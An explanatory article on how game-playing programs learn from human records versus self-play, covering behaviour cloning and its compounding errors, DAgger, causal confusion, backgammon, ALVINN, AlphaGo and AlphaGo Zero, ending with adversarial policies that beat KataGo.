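# How imitation of human behaviour shapes what learned game-playing policies do

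## What it means to learn a game from human play

A computer program can learn a game from records of people playing it, from games against itself, or from a mixture of the two. Human records are plentiful. In *Human-aligned Chess with a Bit of Search*, Zhang, Jacob and colleagues (2024) trained a chess program on 91 million games that people had played on the website Lichess in a single year. A program that copies such records learns what players tend to do, including their habits and mistakes, while one that plays against itself learns what wins and may find moves that few people would consider.

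A *situation* is the information a player has when choosing what to do. In chess, this is the position on the board and whose turn it is; in a card game, it is the player's own hand and the cards on the table. An *action* is one of the choices available in that situation. A *policy* is a rule that gives each possible action a probability in each situation. The probability of action a in situation s is usually written π(a | s). In current programs, the policy is usually a neural network, a very large formula containing numbers, called weights, that change during training.

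*Reward* is the number that a learning system tries to maximize, such as +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. Chess gives a reward only at the end of the game, while many video games give points during play. Designers often discount later rewards. With a discount factor of 0.9 per step, a point that arrives ten steps later counts for about 0.35 of a point now. Santana (2025), in *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning*, describes the reward as a stand-in for the designer's goal, chosen in the hope that a program that maximizes it will also do what the designer wanted.

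### Copying recorded moves

*Behaviour cloning* trains a policy to predict the action that a human took in each recorded situation. Engineers first cut the recorded games into pairs, each holding one situation and the action that followed it. The network takes in the situation and puts out a probability for every action. Training then computes a penalty, the loss, from the probability that the network gave to the human's action:

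$$\text{loss} = -\ln \pi(a_{\text{human}} \mid s)$$

The loss is 0.51 if the network gave the human's move a probability of 0.6, 2.30 if it gave 0.1, and 4.61 if it gave 0.01, regardless of who won the game. Gradient descent adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the average loss over a batch of pairs, then moves on to the next batch, usually passing through the whole record many times.

The logarithm comes from calculating how probable the whole record would be if the policy had chosen the moves. If the pairs are treated as independent, which moves from the same game are not quite, that probability is a product with one factor per recorded move, and the logarithm turns the product into a sum. When the action is a quantity such as a steering angle, engineers often use the squared difference between the predicted and human actions instead. But if half the drivers swerve 30 degrees left around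 an obstacle and half swerve 30 degrees right, the prediction with the smallest average squared error is straight ahead, into the obstacle.

The network can take in more than the current situation. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of learning for machines that act in the physical world, writes the loss with the history and the task as extra inputs. In chess, *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) includes both players' strength ratings and the seven preceding positions, because people plan and their earlier moves hint at the next one. The result is still a *clone*, meaning a policy produced by behaviour cloning alone, without reward or search.

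Suppose that in some chess position 60% of players recapture with a pawn (move A), 30% recapture with a knight (move B), and 10% overlook a threat and lose their queen (move C). A perfectly trained clone gives these moves probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. It can then choose a move in two ways. It can sample, which means drawing a move at random with those probabilities. Over a thousand visits to the position, it then loses its queen about a hundred times, the same rate as the players. Or it can take the most probable move every time, in which case it always plays A and never plays the blunder C or the good move B. Zhang and colleagues built a version of their chess program for each option.

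Always choosing a policy's most probable move works like taking a majority vote of the players it learned from. The vote removes errors that vary from player to player, so the program may well play better than most of those players. But when most players make the same error, the program makes it every time.

### KL divergence

The Kullback–Leibler divergence, or *KL divergence*, measures how far one probability distribution is from another. For two distributions P and Q over the same actions,

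$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_a P(a) \ln \frac{P(a)}{Q(a)}$$

The KL divergence between two distributions is zero when they are equal and positive otherwise. Let P be the players' move frequencies of 60%, 30% and 10%, and let Q be an overconfident policy that gives the same moves 90%, 5% and 5%. The three terms of KL(P‖Q) are 0.6 ln(0.6/0.9) = −0.243, 0.3 ln(0.3/0.05) = 0.538 and 0.1 ln(0.1/0.05) = 0.069, which add up to 0.364.

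Behaviour cloning reduces this quantity. In the example position, the overconfident policy has an average loss of 1.262 and the perfect clone 0.898, a difference of 0.364. The remaining 0.898 comes from the variety among the players, and no amount of training on this position alone removes it. *Control-Aware Command Generation for Asynchronous Control and Action Inference with Vision-Based Policies* (2026) gives the general result that minimising the expected KL divergence from the demonstrator is equivalent to maximising the expected log-probability of the demonstrated actions.

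The divergence depends on the order of the two distributions, so swapping P and Q in the example gives 0.241 instead of 0.364. Putting the human distribution first penalises the program more heavily for missing moves that people play, and the divergence becomes infinite if the program gives any of those moves zero probability. Putting the program's distribution first penalises it more heavily for playing moves that people rarely choose, and the divergence becomes infinite if it plays a move that people never play.

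### Self-play and search

*Self-play* needs no human games. It is a form of reinforcement learning, which adjusts a policy to raise its reward, and the learner's opponents or partners are copies of itself. The copies may be present or past versions, as *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2024) defines the term. In a simple version for chess, the program plays a game against its copy. When one side wins, training makes the winner's moves slightly more probable in the positions where they occurred, and the loser's slightly less. Both sides play many good and bad moves, but over a very large number of games the good ones turn up more often on the winning side.

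*Beyond Games* (2023), a review of methods that combine neural networks with look-ahead, points out that self-play has the advantage of always giving the learner an opponent of comparable skill, which improves as training goes on. A beginner that played only grandmasters would lose every game and get the same reward whatever it tried.

*Search* means looking ahead at possible continuations before choosing an action. The program tries a candidate move on an internal board, then the likely replies, then its own answers to those, and estimates how promising the resulting positions are. It plays the candidate with the best estimated outcome. In the example position, a very short search shows that move C loses the queen. Most games have far too many continuations for a program to examine them all, so many programs use a policy to choose which ones to follow, and a separate estimate of who is likely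 to win to judge the positions where the search stops.

Search runs while the program plays and doesn't change its weights, so engineers can add it to any policy, including one that learned only from people. The combined player is no longer a clone in the sense above, because its choices depend on which moves win as well as which moves people play.

### Measuring strength and resemblance

Chess measures strength with *Elo ratings*, which the physicist and chess master Arpad Elo devised. The difference between two players' ratings predicts the result between them. For players A and B with ratings $R_A$ and $R_B$, the expected score of A, counting a draw as half a win, is

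$$E_A = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_B - R_A)/400}}$$

The stronger player's expected score is 0.64 with a rating gap of 100 points, 0.76 with a gap of 200 and 0.91 with a gap of 400. If draws are rare, an expected score of 0.76 means roughly a 75% chance of winning. After each game, a player's rating rises if they scored more than expected and falls if they scored less. Ratings are meaningful only within the pool of players who produced them, so a rating from one website does not carry over to another. As a rough guide, Monroe and colleagues put weak players near 500 and the strongest humans near 3000.

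An Elo rating depends on results alone. Two programs with the same rating may play nothing like each other, or like any person.

Resemblance to human play needs its own measure, usually *move-matching accuracy*, the share of recorded positions in which a model's most probable move is the one the human played. Researchers commonly leave out some positions. Zhang and colleagues dropped the first five moves of each game, which a model can memorise, and moves by players with under 30 seconds left, which are close to random. That left 884,049 test positions.

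Even a perfect clone cannot match every human move. In the example position, it matches only 60% of players, because the other 40% chose different moves. *Maia-2* (2024), which presents a model of human chess moves, puts the highest achievable accuracy far below 100%, partly because the same player will not always choose the same move in the same position.

The measure is also blunt, as a comparison of three policies in the example position shows.

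| Probabilities for A / B / C | Average loss | KL divergence from the players | Move-matching accuracy | Average probability given to the human's move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 / 30 / 10 | 0.898 | 0 | 60% | 46% |
| 90 / 5 / 5 | 1.262 | 0.364 | 60% | 56% |
| 100 / 0 / 0 | infinite | infinite | 60% | 60% |

All three policies have the same accuracy, although only the 60/30/10 policy describes the players correctly. The last column is what *UniMaia* (2026), a paper on steering human-like chess models with language, calls expected accuracy. On this position it ranks the policies in reverse order, giving the best score to the one that gives moves B and C zero probability. The loss does not have this fault, so *Maia-2* reports perplexity beside accuracy. Perplexity is e raised to the average loss. For the perfect clone here it is about 2.5, equivalent to choosing among two and a half equally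 likely moves.

### Opponents and partners

Chess is a *two-player zero-sum game*, meaning that one side's gain is exactly the other's loss. An *equilibrium* is a set of policies, one per player, from which no player can gain by changing only their own policy. In rock-paper-scissors, the equilibrium is for both players to choose each sign a third of the time. In two-player zero-sum games, a player who follows an equilibrium policy and plays each side equally often will not lose on average to any opponent, so the player does not need to know how people play.

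Games with partners offer no such guarantee. Suppose two drivers meet on a narrow road, and each must keep left or keep right. Both score 1 if they pick the same side and 0 if they do not. Both keeping left and both keeping right are equilibria. A *convention* is one of several equally workable ways to coordinate, and it succeeds only if the partners share it. The reward is the same for either side of the road, so a newcomer cannot work out from it which side the local drivers use, but can learn this from a record of their driving. Many games mix the two cases, with partners on one's own team and opponents on the other.

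### Moves, strength and intent

A policy might share people's moves, their strength, or their intent, meaning what they were trying to achieve. Luo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era*, treat matching human actions and maximising strength as different objectives. They add that checking a predicted move requires different evidence from checking an inferred preference.

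A clone's loss takes no account of how much its departures from human play weaken its game. Suppose a clone copies its players exactly, except that in every position it gives a 2% probability to a losing blunder that none of them would make. Its average loss rises by only 0.02, but if it samples its moves, the chance of at least one such blunder in a 40-move game is 1 − 0.98⁴⁰, or about 55%. If a clone's only fault is instead to swap the shares of moves A and B, and the two recaptures are equally good, its loss in that position rises by 0.21, ten times as much, yet it plays exactly as well as before.

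A player's intent is harder to learn, because the game record does not contain it. A player who lost a queen may have overlooked the threat, misjudged a deliberate sacrifice, or been a parent letting a child win. The data would show the same position and move in each case. Lin (2025), in *Playstyle and Artificial Intelligence*, distinguishes a player's intention from the resulting behaviour. Lin argues that one behaviour can fit several sets of preferences, which makes it difficult and perhaps impossible to infer the preferences unambiguously. Some methods try to infer the reward behind people's actions and then pursue it, whereas behaviour cloning copies the actions without inferring a reward.

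A policy may not need to learn the expert's intent separately if good demonstrations already convey it. Han, Vanniasinghe and colleagues (2025), who train robots to move among pedestrians in *Ratatouille*, hold that the objective is implicit in what the expert does, so a policy that reliably reproduces expert-like actions should behave as the expert would. Santana points out that cloning usually also assumes the expert acts optimally. That may be close enough to true for a skilled operator steering a robot, but it is plainly false for the average chess player.

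A reward also doesn't establish what people want a program to do. A reward of +1 for winning fits if they want a program that wins. But Zhang and colleagues meant their chess program to be a sparring partner that wins about half its games against players of every level, and a program that always wins would not serve that purpose.

Behaviour cloning scores a policy only on how well its moves match the players' moves. This leaves open how much of the players' strength and intent the policy also learns.

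## Backgammon, driving and the first theory of copying errors (1989 to 2024)

Backgammon allows an unusually close comparison between copying and self-play, because Gerald Tesauro built a strong program of each kind. Two players roll dice and move their checkers in opposite directions along a track of 24 numbered points. The first to take all their checkers off the board wins. A checker alone on a point is exposed, meaning that it goes back to the far end of the track if an opposing checker lands there.

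Neurogammon, the predecessor of TD-Gammon, learned from recorded expert games, treating the expert's move in each position as the correct answer. *Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon* (Tesauro, 1995) describes its inputs as the number of checkers on each point plus a few hand-made features that encoded concepts experts use. Neurogammon won the backgammon championship at the 1989 International Computer Olympiad and played at a strong intermediate human level.

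TD-Gammon, the later program, copied nobody's moves. Its network estimates the outcome of a position, and the program plays both sides, choosing the legal move that leads to the best estimate. After each move, training pulls the earlier estimates towards the latest one, and at the end of the game it pulls them towards the actual result:

$$w_{t+1} - w_t = \alpha\,(Y_{t+1} - Y_t)\sum_{k=1}^{t}\lambda^{t-k}\,\nabla_w Y_k$$

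Here $Y_t$ is the estimate at step t, w is the network's weights, α is a small constant, and $\nabla_w Y_k$ is the change in weights that would raise the estimate at step k fastest. The number λ sets how far back a correction reaches. With λ = 0.7, a position three moves earlier gets about a third of the correction. The weights started random, so the first games lasted hundreds or even thousands of moves, compared with 50 or 60 in games between people. Within a few thousand games the network had learned to hit exposed checkers and protect its own.

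| Program | Learned from | Inputs | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neurogammon | Expert games | Board and expert features | Strong intermediate level |
| Early self-play network | 200,000 games against itself | Board only | About equal to Neurogammon |
| TD-Gammon 1.0 (1991) | Self-play | Board and expert features | Lost 13 points in 51 games against world-class players |
| TD-Gammon 2.0 (1992) | More self-play, with a short search added | Board and expert features | Lost 7 points in 38 games against top players |
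| TD-Gammon 2.1 | Self-play, with a short search | Board and expert features | Lost 1 point in 40 games against former world champion Bill Robertie |

The fairest comparison is between Neurogammon and TD-Gammon 1.0, since both used the same expert features. Tesauro reports that TD-Gammon, the self-taught program, was far stronger, but the gap can't be measured exactly because Neurogammon has no score against the same opponents. Robertie estimated that TD-Gammon 1.0 would lose 0.2 to 0.25 points a game to world-class players, while most commercial programs of the time would lose well over one point. Forty games with dice are too few to separate two players of similar strength, so the near-tie in the last row is weak evidence of their relative strength.

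Self-play seems to have mattered more than the particular update rule. In *Co-Evolution in the Successful Learning of Backgammon Strategy*, Pollack and Blair also produced a competitive player through self-play, using simple hill-climbing that started from a network with all its weights set to zero. Backgammon itself probably helped too. Tesauro points out that the dice force a self-taught program into varied positions, whereas in a game without chance it might explore only a narrow set of positions and settle on a terrible strategy that works when it plays itself.

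### The opening moves that experts gave up

For about 30 years, nearly all experts who opened with a roll of 2-1, 4-1 or 5-1 used the 1 to move a checker from their 6 point to their 5 point. This move, called slotting, exposes the checker to a hit but leads to a strong position if the opponent misses. In 1992 Robertie published an analysis in which TD-Gammon had repeatedly played out the alternatives to the end of the game with different dice. Slotting did worse than splitting the two rearmost checkers, which means moving one of them from the 24 point to the 23 point. A few top players tried splitting and did well in tournaments. By 1995 nearly everyone split, and slotting had almost vanished from tournament play.

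That analysis used TD-Gammon to evaluate the move it already preferred, so it would be weak evidence without the tournament results. Besides the openings, another example comes from the final of the 1988 World Cup, where Joe Sylvester, then the highest-rated player in the world, rolled 4-4 and made a play that three world-class commentators approved. TD-Gammon's analysis favoured a different play by nearly a tenth of a point, and most experts came to accept it.

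A clone of expert play from the 1980s would have slotted almost every time. Having the clone always choose its most probable move would not have helped, because the experts agreed on slotting.

### A driver who never leaves the centre of the road

Copying can also fail when the teacher makes no mistakes. ALVINN was a neural network that steered a converted Chevrolet van at Carnegie Mellon University. Pomerleau trained the first version on 1,200 simulated road images. His paper *ALVINN* already warned that a network learning from a human driver would need examples of both accurate driving and returning to the centre of the road after a mistake.

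Pomerleau (1991), in *Efficient Training of Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation*, then trained the network on a person's driving. The network received a 30 by 32 pixel camera image and used 30 output units to represent the steering directions it chose among. Five minutes of human driving at about 4 miles per hour was enough to train it. But the person kept to the middle of the road, so the recording had no images from near the edge and no examples of steering back. If the network drifted slightly, it would receive images unlike any in its training.

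Pomerleau solved this by making the missing examples in software. The program shifted each camera image sideways in steps of 0.25 metres, seven to the left and seven to the right, and corrected the steering direction to match. With these extra images, ALVINN drove at up to 20 miles per hour, the van's top speed, for up to half a mile.

The repair depends on geometry, which lets a programmer calculate how to steer a van that is one metre too far left. No comparable formula gives the move an expert would have made in a backgammon position the expert never reached.

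### How copying errors compound

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, turned the problem into a theorem. Suppose a task lasts T steps and each step costs between 0 and 1. Let J(π*) be the human's expected total cost and J(π) the clone's. Let ε be the clone's average chance per step of choosing a different action from the human, measured in situations that the human reaches. Then, as Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, restate the result,

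$$J(\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + T^2\varepsilon$$

The argument is short if the human always acts the same way in the same situation:

1. Until its first error, the clone has done exactly what the human would have done. It is therefore still in situations that the human reaches, where the error rate ε applies.
2. The chance of at least one error in T steps is no more than the sum of the T separate chances, which is Tε.
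3. After the first error, the clone may be in situations missing from the human record, and ε says nothing about how it will behave there. At worst it pays the full cost of 1 on every step, which adds at most T.
4. The expected extra cost is therefore at most Tε times T.

With ε = 0.001 and T = 100, the clone makes an average of 0.1 errors per run in the situations the human encounters. If each error counted as 1 and had no later effect, the expected total would be 0.1. The bound is 10, a hundred times as much. The clone reaches 10 only if all its errors fall on the first step, so that one run in ten goes wrong at once and loses all 100 steps. If the errors are spread evenly and each one loses that step and all later ones, the expected total is about 4.9. Doubling the task to 200 steps raises the bound to 40, while the total without compounding only doubles, to 0.2.

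This is a worst case, and in many tasks a mistake does less damage. Ross and colleagues measure the damage with a number u, the most that a single wrong action can add to the total cost if the human takes over straight afterwards. They prove that a policy with error rate ε *in the situations it reaches itself* has an extra cost of at most uTε. In the example, this limit is again 0.1 if u = 1, but it rises to 10 if u = 100, where one mistake ruins the whole run.

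### Asking the human about the learner's mistakes

To make use of the better bound, the learner needs a low error rate in the situations its own play leads to, so it needs human answers there. *DAgger* (Dataset Aggregation) collects them. A human first plays normally, and engineers train a policy on the record. That policy then plays while the human labels each situation it reaches with the action they would have taken. The engineers add these examples to the earlier data, train a new policy on all of it, and repeat the cycle. At the end, they keep the policy that does best in validation.

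DAgger's guarantee uses the error rate of the best single policy on all the data collected. This rate may be higher than the ε of ordinary cloning, because one policy has to handle both normal play and recovery from mistakes.

Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on Super Tux Kart, a racing game, with a human expert. The track floats in space, so the kart can fall off. The policy set the steering five times a second from a weighted sum of the pixel colours in a 25 by 19 image. With ordinary cloning, more laps of human driving did not reduce the number of falls, because the laps were nearly all alike. A policy trained with an earlier interactive method by Ross and Bagnell still fell about twice a lap after 20 rounds of training. DAgger's policy stopped falling after 15 rounds of one lap each.

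In the second test, on Super Mario Bros., the expert was a planning program with full access to the game's internal state, so the result concerns copying in general rather than copying people. Cloning again stopped improving, partly because Mario kept getting stuck against obstacles. The planner always jumped from a distance, so it had never shown what to do right up against one. DAgger's policy travelled an average of 2,980 units on stages about 4,200 to 4,300 units long. The average rose to 3,030 when the planner also took some of the actions during early data collection, which got Mario moving again and produced more varied examples.

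DAgger requires an expert to be available throughout training, which is often impractical and may be dangerous when the learner is driving a real car.

### When more information makes a clone worse

Some clones fail because they rely on the wrong part of their input. de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019), in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, give the example of a car with a dashboard light that comes on whenever the driver brakes. A clone whose camera view includes the dashboard can learn to brake when the light is on. This rule is almost always right in the recordings, but on the road the clone never brakes, because the light comes on only once the brakes are applied. A clone that cannot see the dashboard has to use the pedestrian ahead instead, and it drives well.

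The fault barely lowers accuracy on recorded driving. Suppose a recording has 1,000 steps and the driver stops once. The brake-light rule is wrong on only two steps, when braking starts and when it ends, so it matches the driver on 99.8% of steps even though a car that follows it never stops.

De Haan and colleagues tested the effect on two simulated control tasks, MountainCar and Hopper, and the Atari games Pong, Enduro and UpNDown. They trained pairs of clones with identical networks on the same computer-generated demonstrations. One clone in each pair also received the demonstrator's previous action, shown in the Atari games as a small number on the screen. All the clones predicted held-out demonstrations almost perfectly. With enough data, the clones without the previous action approached the demonstrator's score. The clones with it needed many more demonstrations to do equally well,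 or never did. In Pong, the clone that received the previous action predicted the demonstrations better but played worse.

The same pattern appears in driving results by Dequan Wang and colleagues, which de Haan and colleagues reproduce. Wang's clones drove in the video game Grand Theft Auto V, some with a history of the car's recent positions and some without.

| Input | Prediction error on held-out driving | Distance driven | Interventions | Collisions |
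|---|---|---|---|---|
| With history | 0.834 | 144.9 | 2.94 | 6.49 |
| Without history | 0.989 | 269.0 | 1.30 | 3.38 |

The clone with less information did better on all three driving measures, although the collision counts varied a lot between runs and are weak evidence on their own. Malyshau (2026), in *Cortex*, reports something similar for a clone of human play in the shooting game Quake. Adding action history improved the clone's offline scores but did not consistently improve its play.

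Pomerleau had met a version of this problem in the first ALVINN. One output of that network indicated whether the road was lighter or darker than its surroundings, and this output was fed back as an input with the next image. It rarely changed, so the network could have scored well by repeating it. Pomerleau fed in random values early in training to prevent this.

De Haan and colleagues' remedy was to train one network with randomly chosen inputs hidden, so that it could act on any subset of them. They then had it play with different subsets to find which earned the most reward. On MountainCar and Hopper, tens of episodes closed most of the gap. The result is no longer a pure clone, since reward determines which inputs it uses. Choosing the inputs by asking an expert instead of measuring reward worked on those two tasks but failed on the Atari games.

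Later methods are meant to work without either. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) deals with clones that repeat the previous action, using a method that trains from recordings alone. *GABRIL* (2025) uses data on where people looked to steer the clone towards the causes of their actions.

### The 2024 revision

For over a decade, the T² bound was a standard argument for interactive methods such as DAgger. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, show that cloning with the logarithmic loss, the usual −ln π(a | s), can avoid the quadratic growth under certain conditions. For a demonstrator who always acts the same way in the same situation, they prove that with probability at least 1 − δ,

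$$J(\pi^*) - J(\hat\pi) \le \frac{8R\,\ln(2|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}$$

J now stands for expected total reward rather than cost. R is the range of that total, n is the number of recorded runs, and |Π| is the number of policies the network could represent. The length of the task, T, does not appear in the bound. In a game that scores 0 for a loss and 1 for a win, R is 1 however long the game lasts. In a task that gives a reward of up to 1 on every step, R equals T, so the bound grows in proportion to T rather than T².

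The improvement comes at step 2 of the earlier argument, which estimated the error rate per step and multiplied it by T to get the chance of any error in a run. Foster and colleagues bound that chance directly. In a simplified version of their reasoning, suppose a candidate policy would disagree with the demonstrator at least once in a fraction ρ of runs. The chance that it matches the demonstrator in all n recorded runs is (1 − ρ)ⁿ, which shrinks quickly as n grows. With 1,000 candidate policies and 10,000 recorded games, one can be 99% sure that every candidate matching the whole record would disagree with the demonstrator in at most 0.12% of new games, whether a game has 10 moves or 1,000. Real networks can represent far more than 1,000 policies, but the bound grows only with the logarithm of that number.

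The older theorem still holds because a clone with a given error rate per step can do as badly as the theorem allows. Counting errors by run also describes the brake-light clone better, since it is wrong on 0.2% of steps but in every run that includes a stop.

The result assumes that the network can represent the demonstrator's policy exactly. If even the best available policy errs at some rate per step, the loss in performance can again grow with the length of the task, although a stricter measure of fit that compares whole runs avoids this. The linear steering rule in the Super Tux Kart test could hardly have represented a human driver, so DAgger's success there does not conflict with the theorem. The theorem also assumes that the policy shares its weights across all steps, as nearly all current networks do.

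People rarely satisfy the remaining condition, that the demonstrator always acts the same way in the same situation. When the demonstrator's actions vary, the guaranteed loss can shrink only with the square root of n, so halving it takes four times as many recordings. If the task gives rewards on every step, the number of runs needed can again grow as T² in the worst case, and Foster and colleagues prove that interactive methods cannot avoid this. The guarantee remains independent of length for games that reward only the final result.

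Their experiments match the theory where its assumptions hold. When they trained clones on a simulated walking figure and the Atari game Beamrider, the shortfall did not grow with the length of the task. The demonstrators were neural networks, and each clone had the same architecture as its demonstrator, so it could represent the demonstrator's policy. On a task of closing brackets in the right order, the shortfall grew with length, apparently because longer strings require a more complex policy.

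Interaction can still help for other reasons. Foster and colleagues construct a two-step task where the demonstrator's first action follows a very complicated pattern, but the second can easily repair a wrong first action. A clone needs many recordings to learn the pattern, while DAgger can skip it and quickly learn the repair. They call the example somewhat contrived, though many real tasks also have mistakes that are easier to correct than to avoid. Malyshau's Quake clone learned from about 475 hours of human play and never finished the first level in 40 attempts. Malyshau considers its failures consistent with drift into situations that the recordings rarely cover, and suggests adding recordings of people correcting such mistakes.

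## Go with and without human games (2016 to 2026)

Tesauro built two backgammon programs, one that copied experts and one that taught itself. AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, used both methods in turn. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, used no human games.

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a 19 by 19 grid, and each tries to surround more territory than the other. A player captures a connected group of enemy stones by filling every empty point next to it. A typical position has about 250 legal moves, compared with about 35 in chess. The best programs before AlphaGo played like strong amateurs.

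### From a clone to a search program

AlphaGo first learned to play by imitating human moves. In *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search*, Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016) trained a network on about 30 million positions from 160,000 games between strong players on the Go server KGS. The most accurate version matched 57.0% of the human moves in games held back for testing, compared with 44.4% for the best earlier result.

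The program that played in matches used a smaller network with 55.4% accuracy. The version with 57.0% accuracy averaged its predictions over eight rotations and reflections of the board, so it took 55 milliseconds per position instead of 5. It beat the smaller network in 69% of games when choosing moves without search. It won only 5% inside AlphaGo's search, which examines fewer positions when the network is slow.

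In the next stage, self-play, a second network started with the clone's weights and played against randomly chosen earlier versions of itself, with only the result of the game as its reward. After 1.28 million games, which took a day, it won more than 80% of its games against the clone. Without search, it won 85% of its games against Pachi, the strongest open-source program of the time, which ran 100,000 simulations per move. The best earlier clone had won 11% of its games against Pachi.

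AlphaGo also needed a value network, which estimates who will win from a given position. Silver and colleagues first trained one on the human games, but it memorised the results. Its mean squared error was 0.19 on the training games and 0.37 on new ones. The human games contained millions of positions but only 160,000 results, and successive positions in a game differ by a single stone. Self-play could supply as many games as necessary, so they then trained a network on 30 million positions, each from a different self-play game. Its error was 0.226 on the training positions and 0.234 on new ones.

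### What the human probabilities do in the search

AlphaGo's search runs many simulations from the current position. Each one follows a line of play through the positions examined so far, and at every position it takes the action a with the highest value of

$$Q_a + \frac{c\,P_a\sqrt{N}}{1 + N_a}$$

$Q_a$ is the average evaluation of the positions that earlier simulations reached through that action, $N_a$ is the number of those simulations, and N is the total for all the actions in the position. $P_a$ is the probability that the clone gives the action, and c is a constant, set to 5 in AlphaGo. When a simulation reaches a new position, AlphaGo averages the value network's estimate with the result of one fast play-out to the end of the game. It then updates the average and the counts for every action the simulation took to reach that position. When time runs out, it plays the move with the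 most simulations.

If every move looks equally good, this rule divides the simulations in proportion to the clone's probabilities, so a move that 30% of players would choose gets about 30% of the simulations. As simulations accumulate, the second term shrinks and the choice of move depends more on the evaluations. The rule therefore works much like a KL penalty that weakens with more search.

The clone made AlphaGo much stronger, raising its Elo rating to 2890 from the 2077 it had with a far simpler move predictor. The clone playing alone, without search, was rated 1517.

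The self-play network beat the clone in four games out of five but was worse at guiding the search. Silver and colleagues presume that this is because humans choose a diverse set of promising moves, whereas reinforcement learning concentrates on the single best one. They report no experiment that tests this explanation, but it fits the search rule. If a network gives one move 99% probability, only 1% of the early simulations go to all the others, so the search is slow to find an alternative when that move has a flaw. For evaluating positions, a value network trained on the self-play network's games worked better than one based on the clone's, so AlphaGo combined that value network with the clone's move suggestions.

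In October 2015 this program beat the European champion, Fan Hui, 5–0 in formal games and 3–2 in faster informal ones.

### Move 37

In March 2016 a stronger version of AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles, by four games to one. On move 37 of the second game, which AlphaGo won, it placed a stone on the fifth line from the edge, where professional commentators expected the third or fourth. David Silver, who led the project, later said that the network had estimated the chance of a human playing there at about one in 10,000.

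The search rule shows how so improbable a move can win out. If all moves look equally good at first, a move with a probability of 0.0001 gets its first simulation after roughly 10,000 others. Suppose that by then the players' favourite has a probability of 0.6, 6,000 simulations and an average evaluation of 0.50, and that the first simulation of the strange move returns 0.60. The favourite now scores 0.50 + 0.05 = 0.55 and the strange move 0.60 + 0.025 = 0.625, so the next simulation goes to the strange move again. If its average stays near 0.60, it keeps getting simulations, and after about 6,000 more it overtakes the favourite and AlphaGo plays it. (The evaluations here are invented.)

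The human probabilities make the search try an unusual move later, but they do not rule it out. The delay can still change which move the program plays, because a search that stops after 5,000 simulations would never have tried this one.

### AlphaGo Zero

Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, removed the human games in 2017. AlphaGo Zero has a single network, which takes in the board and its recent history and puts out both move probabilities p and an estimate v of the result. It starts with random weights, and training repeats four steps:

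1. The program plays against itself. Before each move it runs 1,600 simulations with a search rule like AlphaGo's, using p as the probabilities and v as the evaluation.
2. The share of simulations that each move received becomes a new set of probabilities, π. These usually favour much stronger moves than p does, because the search has looked ahead.
3. The program chooses its move from π and plays on to the end, which gives the result z, +1 or −1.
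4. Training adjusts the weights so that p moves closer to π and v moves closer to z.

The loss for one position is

$$(z - v)^2 - \sum_a \pi_a \ln p_a$$

plus a small term that keeps the weights from growing large. The second part is the loss of behaviour cloning, with the program's own search in the place of the human. AlphaGo Zero copies a player somewhat better than itself, and that player improves with every round because its search uses the improved network.

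During self-play, the program also mixes random noise, with a weight of 25%, into the move probabilities at the start of each search, so that it may try any legal move, even one that the new network rates as hopeless.

AlphaGo Zero's first run lasted about three days and 4.9 million games. After 36 hours it overtook AlphaGo Lee, the version that had beaten Lee Sedol, and at the end of the run it beat AlphaGo Lee 100 games to 0. A second run with a larger network took 40 days and 29 million games. The resulting program won 89 to 11 against AlphaGo Master, which had beaten top professionals 60–0 online.

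Neither score isolates the effect of human data, because AlphaGo Zero also had a better network design than AlphaGo Lee. When Silver and colleagues trained the old and new designs on the same games, two of the design changes each added about 600 Elo points. AlphaGo Master is a closer comparison because it used AlphaGo Zero's algorithm and network design but started from human games. However, it also kept AlphaGo Lee's handmade inputs and fast play-outs.

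Silver and colleagues made a cleaner comparison by training a network with the same design as AlphaGo Zero on the KGS games and testing it on a separate set of professional games.

| Network | Professional moves matched | Error in predicting the winner |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on human games | 54.3% | 0.207 |
| Self-play, 3 days | 49.0% | 0.177 |
| Self-play, larger network, 40 days | 51.3% | 0.180 |

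The human-trained network predicted the professionals' moves better than the self-taught network did. But with search added to both, the self-taught player was beating the human-trained one within the first 24 hours of training. The self-taught network also predicted the winners of games between people more accurately, although it had not been trained on any.

This comparison settles the question only for pure copying. The human-trained network had no self-play stage, so the comparison does not show whether a program that starts from human games and then trains by self-play for just as long would end up weaker, equal or stronger.

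AlphaGo Zero matched 49.0% of professional moves with no human data, so much of the resemblance between a clone and the players it imitates must come from the game itself. During training, AlphaGo Zero rediscovered common professional corner sequences, then later preferred variations that professionals had not known.

AlphaGo Zero learned in a less human order. In a *ladder*, one player chases a group diagonally across the board, threatening capture at every step, and the group's escape depends on whether a friendly stone lies in its path. Ladders are among the first things human beginners learn, but AlphaGo Zero understood them only late in training. The original AlphaGo didn't have to learn to work them out, because its inputs included the result of a ladder calculation.

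DeepMind then generalised the method as AlphaZero, which reached superhuman strength in Go, chess and the Japanese game shogi. Other programs of this kind still had trouble with ladders. Facebook AI (2019) collected 100 ladder positions to test ELF OpenGo, its own version of AlphaZero, and concluded that such programs learn ladders much more slowly than people and cannot generalise from single examples.

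### Weak opponents that beat a superhuman program

KataGo is David Wu's open-source program, based on AlphaZero's approach with several additions that speed up learning. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained opponents solely to beat it. Their adversary played against frozen copies of KataGo, and training used only the adversary's moves. Its search used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. The adversary started with random weights and played weak early versions of KataGo before the strongest one.

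The first adversary exploited the scoring rules by getting KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. It won 99.9% of games when KataGo used no search. Wang and colleagues then barred KataGo from passing while a pass could still change the result, and the adversary lost all 1,000 games.

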